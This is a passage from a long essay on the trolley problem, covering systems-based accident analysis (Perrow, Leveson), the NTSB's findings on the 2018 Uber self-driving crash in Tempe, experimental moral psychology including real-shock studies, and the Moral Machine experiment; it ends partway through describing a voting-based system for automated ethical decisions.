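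Abstraction is unavoidable, because no description includes everything. It is also harmless in a valid argument, because if a description D implies a verdict V, then D together with any further fact E still implies V. A conclusion that follows from "a man is on the side track" therefore holds if the man is Tom, whatever else is true of him. An idealised description is false of Tom, so a conclusion that follows from it may not hold for him. O'Neill thought that much of what critics blame on abstraction is due to idealisation, as when a theory assumes that people are more self-sufficient than anyone is.

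This distinction helps trolley cases less than it may seem to, because the verdicts do not follow from the descriptions in this strict way. When Thomson added the mayor's promise, everything in the original description remained true, yet her verdict changed. Readers of Switch assume that the author has mentioned everything relevant, so their actual premise is "D, and nothing else matters". That premise is false at a track where somebody has promised the man safety. Leaving out promises therefore amounts to idealisation, because the verdict depends on there being none, whereas leaving out the workmen's names is abstraction, since their names don't affect the verdict.

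The same test applies to the ticking time bomb, a story in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to save many innocent people. Stoner and Swartwood accept it as a counterexample to the view that torture is wrong in every possible case, but they call it a gross abuse to infer that real governments should have torture available. In the story, the prisoner knows where the bomb is and nothing else will work. A real interrogator will rarely know whether either condition holds.

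When critics think a trolley case leaves something out, its defenders can invite them to add it and judge the case again. This is a fair challenge, and it is how philosophers discovered that promises matter. Critics can add the history Wood wanted, such as the managers cancelling the inspection, and many of the relationships Scruton found missing, such as the one between Sharp's switchman and his child.

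Kutz's complaint about abortion is harder to answer in this way. Suppose the music lovers kidnap only women, the law forbids the women to disconnect themselves, and those who can afford it travel abroad to have it done. Equality is now part of the violinist story, and many readers will object to the law even if they are unsure whether one woman may disconnect herself. But they are now judging a law rather than what one person may do to another in an emergency. Legislators have months to debate a law and can combine it with other measures, such as better medical care for violinists.

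## The causal system behind a crash

A railway company, like a legislature, has months to act before a trolley runs away. In *The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Marc Steen, who writes about the ethics of technology, asks what the company did with that time. Why did the brakes fail, and why did the trolley have no horn? Had the company cut its maintenance budget or laid off maintenance experts? Did anyone study earlier accidents, and did the company reward staff for reporting faults? Had the driver rested between shifts? What safety standards did the state set for people working on the tracks?

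Steen recommends looking at a technology on three levels. The first is the application itself, such as the brakes and the people directly involved with them. The second is the organisations that build, run and maintain it. The third is society, including who benefits and who is worse off, for example car owners or pedestrians. An investigator who finds a worn brake can ask who set the maintenance budget, and then what rules or contracts made a small budget attractive.

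So far these causes form a simple chain, but they interlock when they also affect one another. Suppose the company punishes drivers who report weak brakes. Drivers stop reporting them, so managers conclude that the brakes are sound and cut the inspection budget, and the brakes get worse. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Steen notes that these loops can improve a system as well as damage it. If the company thanked drivers for their reports, they would report more problems and the brakes would improve.

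### How safety researchers explain accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how complicated systems fail. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he names two properties that together make a system vulnerable. One is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even if they cannot stop it.

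Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because, although they are rare, a system of this kind will eventually have one even if everyone works carefully.

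Perrow thought most accidents were of a more ordinary, preventable kind, in which a part or a person fails. He included the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A crash caused by a trolley's worn-out brakes would be another example. He gave several reasons why preventable accidents continue, including pressure to produce more and investigators who have a stake in the result. He observed that investigators usually blame the operators first, because the company then needs only better operators and can leave the rest of the system alone.

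In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson criticises the common practice of explaining an accident as a chain of events. An investigator can always trace the chain one step further back, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Investigators looking for a person to blame will often stop once they find one.

Leveson's example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot who wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. The pilot had failed to check the new course. But the chart labelled Rozo with an R, the computer did not show that it had selected a distant beacon, and the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate labels. Leveson lists seven such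 explanations. Each is enough to explain why a pilot who wanted Rozo typed "R", but anyone trying to prevent another crash would need all seven.

Leveson and Perrow describe Bhopal differently. Perrow stresses that designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Leveson describes a gradual decline, in which managers shut down refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff until any small error could cause a disaster. A worker left a safety disk out of a pipe, but Leveson thinks something else would have set off the leak if he had put it in. The two accounts are compatible, because managers can avoid a gradual decline if somebody is measuring it.

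Leveson also discusses accidents in which no component fails. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, every component behaved as its designers had planned, but the designers had misunderstood how the components would affect the spacecraft as a whole.

### When a good switch leads to bad brakes

Suppose ten trolleys a year run away on some line, and each kills five people. The company installs a switch, and whoever is standing next to it always turns the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. Deaths fall from 50 a year to 10. Because runaways now do much less damage, the managers spend less on brakes, and eventually 60 trolleys run away each year. Sixty people then die every year, ten more than before the switch.

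| Runaways a year | Deaths if nobody turns the trolleys | Deaths if someone always does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 250 | 50 |
| 60 | 300 | 60 |

If turning the trolley is right in Switch, each of the 60 people who turned one acted rightly. Each saved five people and killed one, and if they had all refused, 300 people would have died. Yet the line is more dangerous than it was at the start, because the managers responded to the switch by neglecting the brakes. If runaways become m times as common, 10 × m people die each year with the switch in use, compared with 50 originally, so relying on it does harm overall once m is greater than five.

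Removing the switch would be a terrible remedy while the brakes are bad. The company should keep it and repair the brakes, which would bring deaths back down to 10. Counting each year's runaways would also help, because managers would notice a problem at the eleventh. If they only compare each year's deaths with the original 50, they will think the line is safer than it used to be until the fifty-first runaway.

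A fivefold increase is extreme, and a smaller one would cancel only part of the benefit. How managers would respond depends on that company, so we can't work it out by thinking about a single trolley.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

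The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. That left enough time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
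| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along it. Herzberg was steadily crossing the road, but the software never kept one classification long enough to detect this.

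Uber's engineers also had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. The company knew people did this. It used moving dummies to train its operators for such encounters, and operators told the NTSB they routinely met jaywalkers.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

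The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also found, on a closed course with a dummy, that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

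That left Vasquez, who looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB found that she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that her phone was streaming a television show. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

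Her inattention had causes too. People are poor at monitoring automated systems, and the NTSB cites research finding that they miss more failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A hypothetical example shows how an operator's reduced attention can outweigh an improvement in the software. If a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and an alert operator catches 95, there are five crashes. If a better system makes only 20 errors but the operator has relaxed and catches half, there are ten.

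Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. In autumn 2017 it switched to a single operator so that it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs. A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company must have known the risk was real, because in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

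Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test self-driving cars, and it set no special safety conditions when a person was inside. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

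Several of these causes depended on one another. Uber could accept software that delayed braking, since an operator was there to brake. The operator had less reason to stay alert because the car usually drove without her help. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking made it more important that the operator watch the road, but removing the second operator made it less likely that anyone would.

People could have foreseen and prevented this crash, so it was not a normal accident by Perrow's standard. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called it "predictable and avoidable". It still resembles the failures that interest Leveson, because the software reported no faults. The delay, the limit on braking and the discarding of positions were all part of its design.

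Perrow warned that investigators tend to blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking whether the same conditions exist where no accident has happened. This worry is reasonable in the Tempe case, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Simulations partly address it by changing some conditions and keeping the rest. When Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, but the result is plausible given what had gone wrong.

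### The same moment with two options

Even a brief description of the crash in the style of a trolley case can reveal a bad rule. A car is 1.2 seconds from hitting a woman, and its software can either brake hard or do nothing for a second. Almost everyone would rightly choose to brake. The NTSB also criticised Uber for ruling out hard braking when it could soften a collision but not prevent it.

But the description leaves out why anybody would write such a rule. Long before the crash, the engineers were deciding how the software should respond to every alarm, including false ones, rather than whether to brake for Elaine Herzberg. Braking hard for something that is not there can also hurt people, because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The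 NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these. The engineers had to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch a real emergency.

The description also gives the software knowledge it did not have. The software classified the pedestrian as an "unknown object" 1.5 seconds before impact and as a "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later. Heather Roff argues in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) that automated vehicles make a sequence of decisions with incomplete information, whereas a trolley case has one decision with known results. In Tempe, the most useful time to act was well before the last decision, when gentle braking would still have been enough.

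Saving Herzberg would not have required killing anyone else. To make the crash resemble Switch, a writer would have to add a second potential victim, such as a cyclist in the only lane the car could swerve into. Readers could then argue about whether the car should swerve without ever learning that Uber had switched off a braking system that might have saved everyone.

### Who was held responsible

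The NTSB does not assign blame, but it does name a probable cause. In this crash, it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with operators' complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lack of oversight. Leveson's criticism of root causes applies here because the NTSB itself considered Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation. The same facts could therefore support naming Uber's reliance on a lone, unsupervised operator as the cause and her distraction as a contributing factor.

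In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that this did not exonerate the company (Laurel Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Her husband and daughter also sued the city over the brick path, which the city tore out.

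Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

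Perrow would have expected the operator, Vasquez, to receive most of the blame. She did deserve some, since she knew the rule against using a phone and an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. A short essay on the trolley problem from Dalhousie University claims that no single person is ever wholly responsible when a complex system fails. That seems true of the Tempe crash, but Vasquez can still be seriously at fault, because blaming Uber more does not require blaming her less.

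Uber's own changes made its later test cars safer, which punishing Vasquez did not do. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Its software now kept an object's previous positions after reclassifying it and no longer delayed emergency braking. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but at the time of the NTSB's report, the state still allowed other companies to test the way Uber had.

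### The choice that remains

A railway with good answers to all of Steen's questions might still have an occasional runaway. Whoever was at the switch would then have to turn the trolley or leave it. Steen suggests shouting to the workers, but if they don't hear, the choice remains. Knowing why the brakes failed would not help with that choice either, unless some of the people on the tracks had a weaker claim to be saved because they were responsible for the danger.

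Studying the system does not settle every moral question for the people who run it, either. On the invented railway, adding a switch to good brakes saves 40 people a year, but ten people on the side track die who would otherwise have lived. An engineer can calculate both figures and still not know whether the company may install the switch. Someone who shares Thomson's later view about the bystander could object to the switch even though it greatly reduces deaths.

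Uber's engineers had a similar problem with false alarms. Software that brakes at the slightest sign of danger protects pedestrians in front of the car but puts people in the vehicles behind at greater risk. Engineers can estimate both risks from test data, but someone has to decide how much weight each deserves. After the crash, Uber limited its tests to 25 mph and found that removing the one-second delay did not increase false alarms. At that speed, its engineers could apparently protect pedestrians without increasing the risk to anyone else, but they had not yet tried the new software on public roads at 45 mph, the limit on the road where Herzberg died.

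## What people's answers to trolley cases measure

Engineers who must weigh one person's risk against another's might hope to find the right weights by asking people. Psychologists have put trolley cases to people for decades, but usually for other reasons. Philosophers treat an answer as evidence about what is right, while psychologists treat it as evidence about how someone thinks or what they would do. The same answer can be good evidence about one of these and poor evidence about another.

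### How stable the answers are

The latest PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, collected the views of about 1,800 philosophers. In Switch, 63% favoured turning the trolley and 13% favoured leaving it alone. In Footbridge, 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question was unclear. The survey asked what one ought to do, which doesn't fit the view, held by Peter Graham, that the bystander may do either. More than 63% of philosophers may therefore think turning the trolley is permissible.

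*Online panels in social science research* reports that numerous studies have found that other people also treat the two cases differently. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers to Switch, Loop and Footbridge from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch, less acceptable in Loop and least acceptable in Footbridge.

A person's verdict on a single case can depend on which cases they read first. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested more than 300 professional philosophers, along with larger groups of other academics and non-academics. They varied the order in which participants rated a series of cases. People who read about pushing a man before they read about throwing a switch were more likely to rate the two acts alike, and the order influenced philosophers as much as everyone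 else.

The order of the cases also influenced whether the philosophers said they accepted the doctrine of double effect. Reading Footbridge first may teach people something, such as how serious it is to kill the one person in Switch, but that would not explain this result, because everyone had read the same cases by then. In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issues or having held a stable opinion beforehand.

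This makes intuitions weaker evidence, because the order in which someone reads two stories has no bearing on what a bystander may do. But Alex Wiegmann and colleagues found in 2012 that order mainly affects judgments about acts that people normally accept. Someone who has just rejected pushing the man becomes less willing to turn the trolley, but someone who has just approved of turning it is hardly more willing to push. The verdict on Switch, which Thomson eventually gave up, is therefore weaker evidence than the verdict on Footbridge.

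### Greene's brain scans

In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues tried to explain why people answer Switch and Footbridge differently. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged 60 dilemmas. Some were like Footbridge, which the researchers called "personal", some were like Switch, which they called "impersonal", and some had nothing to do with morality. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with working memory. The few people who approved of acting in personal dilemmas took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

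Greene developed these results into a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional process makes people recoil from pushing the man, while slower reasoning counts the lives. Psychologists came to call refusals "deontological" and approvals "utilitarian", and *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that these labels describe which moral theory an answer fits. Greene also argued that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to rationalise emotional reactions.

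In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a review of the theory, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that the 2001 scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer, so they could not show that people who approve of pushing use a different process from people who refuse. The slow approvals also have a simpler explanation. Some of the personal dilemmas described acts that fewer than 5% of participants accepted. When other researchers removed these dilemmas from the data, approvals were no longer especially slow.

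Researchers later tried to interfere with the slower process. In 2008 Greene and colleagues had people watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they judged dilemmas. The extra task slowed approvals but did not make them less common. In a later study of more than 1,400 people, neither an extra task nor time pressure changed how many approved.

In another experiment, people had to give an immediate answer and then a considered one. If reasoning has to overcome emotion, many people should reject the sacrifice at first and approve of it later. Only about 11% of the pairs of answers followed this pattern, while about 74% were approvals both times. So about 87% of the final approvals (74 ÷ 85) came from people who had approved from the start.

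The best evidence for the role of emotion comes from a 2007 study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotional reactions. The patients approved of acts like pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Quinlan and Cohen note that researchers disagree about whether this supports Greene's theory. The result does suggest that emotion contributes to refusals, even if the theory is wrong about the timing.

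Emotion does not by itself discredit those refusals. A person may be horrified at the thought of pushing a man to his death because it is a horrifying thing to do. To show that the horror is a mistake, Greene needs to argue that the features that provoke it, such as physical force, are morally irrelevant. Brain scans can help researchers identify those features but cannot establish whether they matter morally.

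### Willingness to sacrifice and concern for others

Quinlan and Cohen also object to labelling people's reasoning by their answers. Someone might turn the trolley because they guessed, made a mistake, or had a reason that is neither utilitarian nor deontological. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to assess dilemmas that other researchers had adapted from Greene's. The five judged that fewer than half presented a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one.

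Kahane and colleagues then asked whether people who approve of sacrifices resemble utilitarians in other ways. A utilitarian thinks everyone's well-being counts equally, including distant strangers', and this can require giving up a lot to help others. In four studies published in 2015, people who approved of more sacrifices in dilemmas scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits and were more tolerant of misconduct in business. They also gave less of their money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. Approving of sacrifices was unrelated to believing that people should help distant strangers.

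In 2018 Kahane and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to hurt some people in order to help more, and "impartial beneficence" is concern for everyone's good without favouring oneself or one's own group. The two are only weakly related among ordinary people. Switch and Footbridge measure the first but reveal little about the second, because the bystander gives up nothing of his own.

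The psychologist Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that people can approve of a sacrifice because they care about the five or because they don't much mind killing the one. They separated these causes by adding dilemmas in which the harm brings little benefit. A callous person may approve of the harm in either kind of dilemma, while someone who cares about results approves only when the benefit is large. Measured this way, concern for results was associated with moral concern. This is a good answer to the claim that all approvals are callous, but it also means that a single answer to Switch cannot show which cause produced it. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway extends the method to choices such as giving people a vaccine that will harm a few and save many more. Kahane, commenting on the essay, thought that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond such cases.

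### Whether a more realistic story would help

In 2014 Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued that trolley cases are a poor guide to moral psychology. They worried that people find the cases amusing, and that the cases are unlike real moral situations and may not trigger the same mental processes. Bauman told Chicago Booth Review (2014) that researchers should study many kinds of situation, such as managers choosing whom to lay off or doctors deciding how long to treat patients who will probably die.

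*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes an experiment that used more familiar stories, in which the victims lost a job, income or property instead of their lives. People still accepted the sacrifice more readily in the version like Switch than in the version like Footbridge, so the contrast between the cases does not depend on runaway trolleys or on death.

Some researchers present the dilemmas in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* notes that this lets them simulate violence they could not ethically inflict on anyone. People seem more willing to sacrifice one person in virtual reality than in written versions, but they still know that nobody will die. To learn whether answers predict what people would do, researchers need a choice that participants believe is real.

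### Five mice and one mouse

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students in Belgium such a choice. Each student entered a laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know this.

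Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the experiment, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. So people were more willing to redirect the harm when they faced the choice in the laboratory than when they only read about it.

The students in the laboratory had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Neither these ratings nor measures of empathy or psychopathy predicted who would press the button. However, students who had been more favourable to sacrifice pressed the button sooner and felt less doubt and discomfort. Among the students who only read about the mice, the ratings did predict what they said they would do.

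That last comparison attracted the most criticism. An odds ratio of 1 means that the ratings have no connection with the choice. The ratio was a statistically significant 2.14 for the imagined mice and a non-significant 1.35 for the real ones. Evans and Brandt (2019) found no significant difference between the two ratios. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their experiment was too small to settle whether the ratios differed, though they still thought the ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. They added that they had never meant to announce the death of trolley dilemmas.

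The students may also have doubted the setup. On average they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come, but they were asked after the timer had run out and nothing had happened, so hindsight may have raised the figure. A student who thought a shock only 45% likely would expect 2.25 mice to suffer if she did nothing (5 × 0.45) and 0.45 if she pressed the button. Doing nothing would still have five times the expected harm, so the doubt does not change which option someone trying to minimize the number of mice hurt should choose. But it could make pressing easier for someone reluctant to cause harm, and so explain part of the difference between 16% and 34%. Against this explanation, Bostyn and colleagues found the same results when they left out the most sceptical students.

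Mice are also an imperfect substitute for people. Robert Nozick considered the view that we should be utilitarians about animals and Kantians about human beings, and many people may feel roughly that way. That attitude cannot explain why real and imaginary mice produced different results, but it does mean that 84% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would turn a real trolley.

Even a large gap between answers and behaviour would not show that the answers were wrong. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money by allowing someone else to receive electric shocks. People were more willing to do this in reality than when the choice was hypothetical, but hardly anyone would conclude that hurting people for money is more acceptable than we thought. The students who pressed the button may have judged the situation better than those who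 only read about it, or they may have pressed because an experimenter had just pointed out the button and was still in the room. Psychologists need to know the size of the gap to predict behaviour, but philosophers asking whether the students should have pressed need a reason to trust one reaction over the other.

### Shocking people

Bostyn and a larger group later repeated the experiment with human beings, and this time the shocks were real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, published in 2025, reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Three of the researchers' assistants wore electrodes on their wrists, and two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In his essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants could do this by going over to the third person, making eye contact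 and pressing a button attached to that person's shoulder.

Participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and these answers predicted their choices to some extent. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". The result is still stronger evidence of a connection than the mouse experiment provided.

Standing closer to the victims made no significant difference to what people did. But in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports research showing that people in hypothetical dilemmas are less willing to sacrifice a potential victim who feels physically closer. Distance may therefore affect people's answers more than their behaviour, although a brief shock is a much milder harm than a death.

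Another test of prediction used money. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, gave 301 people a one-dollar bonus each and showed them 15 scenarios in which a trolley was heading for bags of other participants' bonuses, with up to five bags on each track. Some of the choices decided who got paid. Four or five years earlier, the same people had answered questions about trolleys killing people. Those who had always minimised deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely than the others to always minimise lost bonuses.

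That is an impressive result after so long, but it includes easy scenarios in which one track is empty. When Dickinson looked only at scenarios with unequal numbers of bags on both tracks, the difference shrank to seven points and could have been due to chance. These scenarios also left little to predict, since well over 80% of people destroyed the smaller number of bags in every one. Losing a dollar the experimenter has just handed out is also unlike being hurt. Bostyn and Roets had made a similar objection to earlier experiments in which participants decided which children would lose donated meals.

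### Choosing a second time

The most informative part of the experiment with human beings was the second choice. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, with the same three people. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on 438 participants, found that 35% switched their decision.

Bostyn writes that a person's first choice did not help the researchers predict the second. This is consistent with about two-thirds of people choosing the same way twice if one option was popular in both rounds. For example, if 77% of people choose one option each time and the two choices are unrelated, about 35% will switch (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

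People who switched, redirecting the shock one time but not the other, mostly wanted to spread the pain evenly. Their choice causes three shocks, one to each person. Redirecting both times causes only two, but the same person receives both, and never redirecting causes four. Someone who cares only about minimizing the number of shocks would redirect both times, and someone who thinks it wrong to redirect harm never would. Switching fits neither view, but it makes sense to anyone who cares about fairness.

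Other participants left the shock with the pair, some because they thought suffering together was easier than suffering alone, and some because they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Researchers would usually label both groups' answer deontological, but the first group was thinking about how bad the pain would be, which is a concern about consequences. This supports Quinlan and Cohen's complaint that researchers cannot infer people's reasoning from their choices.

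*TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) cites similar findings from two other papers on repeated decisions, by Bostyn and Roets (2022) and Selina Frechen and colleagues (2022), as evidence that people's moral choices shift with what they chose before and what harm followed.

By the second round of the shock experiment, somebody has already been hurt. A participant who then spares that person is responding to a new fact and may be applying the same principle as before, so this change of choice should not be treated as another order effect. When philosophers judge Switch differently after reading Footbridge, nothing in Switch has changed, and the change counts against their judgement. Switch has no earlier round, so a reader's answer to it cannot show whether they would let the same person bear the harm every time.

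## The Moral Machine and the idea of programming the public's answers

Psychologists have mostly used trolley cases to study how people think. In June 2016 a group at the MIT Media Lab launched a website, the Moral Machine, to find out how people want driverless cars to behave. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Some of the same researchers also used the answers to build a program that could choose for a car.

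### Thirteen crashes

Each dilemma on the site involves a driverless car whose brakes have suddenly failed. Users see one picture of what happens if the car stays on course and another of what happens if it swerves, and they click on the outcome they prefer, with no other options. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

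Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and two focus on each of six factors: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The software also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

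To estimate how much age matters, the researchers compared how often users spared the young and the old, averaging over everything else in the dilemmas. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher. When a young group faces an old one, exactly one of them survives, so users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Users preferred humans over pets and more lives over fewer even more strongly. Among single characters, the probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult, and users spared criminals less often than dogs.

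These figures are averages, so they can hide the kind of interaction between factors that Kagan warned about. For example, the preference for sparing the young might be much stronger when the people at risk are pedestrians than when they are passengers, and the 0.49 would not show it.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were. They found a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe; an Eastern cluster of countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia; and a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some other places with French influence.

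| Preference, strongest first | How it varied between countries |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Similar in all clusters, but stronger in countries with more wealth and a stronger rule of law |
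| Higher status over lower | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern and in more unequal countries |
| Fit over less fit | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Strong in the Southern cluster, and stronger where women have better health and survival |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Similar in all clusters |
| Staying on course over swerving | Differed somewhat between clusters |

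These differences are easy to exaggerate because the project's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses these scores to test robots, lists the United States at 0.68 for sparing more people, Mexico at 0.53, China at 0.21 and Japan at 0.00. Japan's score means its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, not that Japanese users were indifferent to how many people were spared.

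### What the data were for

Awad and colleagues wanted to start a public conversation about rules for driverless cars and to inform the people who write those rules. They warned policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", and said that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They noted, for example, that an official German ethics commission had rejected any distinction by age, and did not say that the commission should reverse its position. They argued for consulting the public largely because people who find a car's rules repugnant may refuse to buy the car or to tolerate it on the road.

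The same article looks forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", once a community has decided what it believes is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) contrasts Awad's claim that the experiment was purely descriptive with a paper in which Awad and two other team members proposed using the answers to automate decisions.

### Turning answers into votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) observed that ethicists have argued over principles for centuries without agreeing. They proposed a four-step system that instead makes ethical decisions by a vote based on a model of the public's preferences.

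The first is to collect comparisons. The researchers used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, or about 14 each. They described every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs it involves and whether they are crossing legally.

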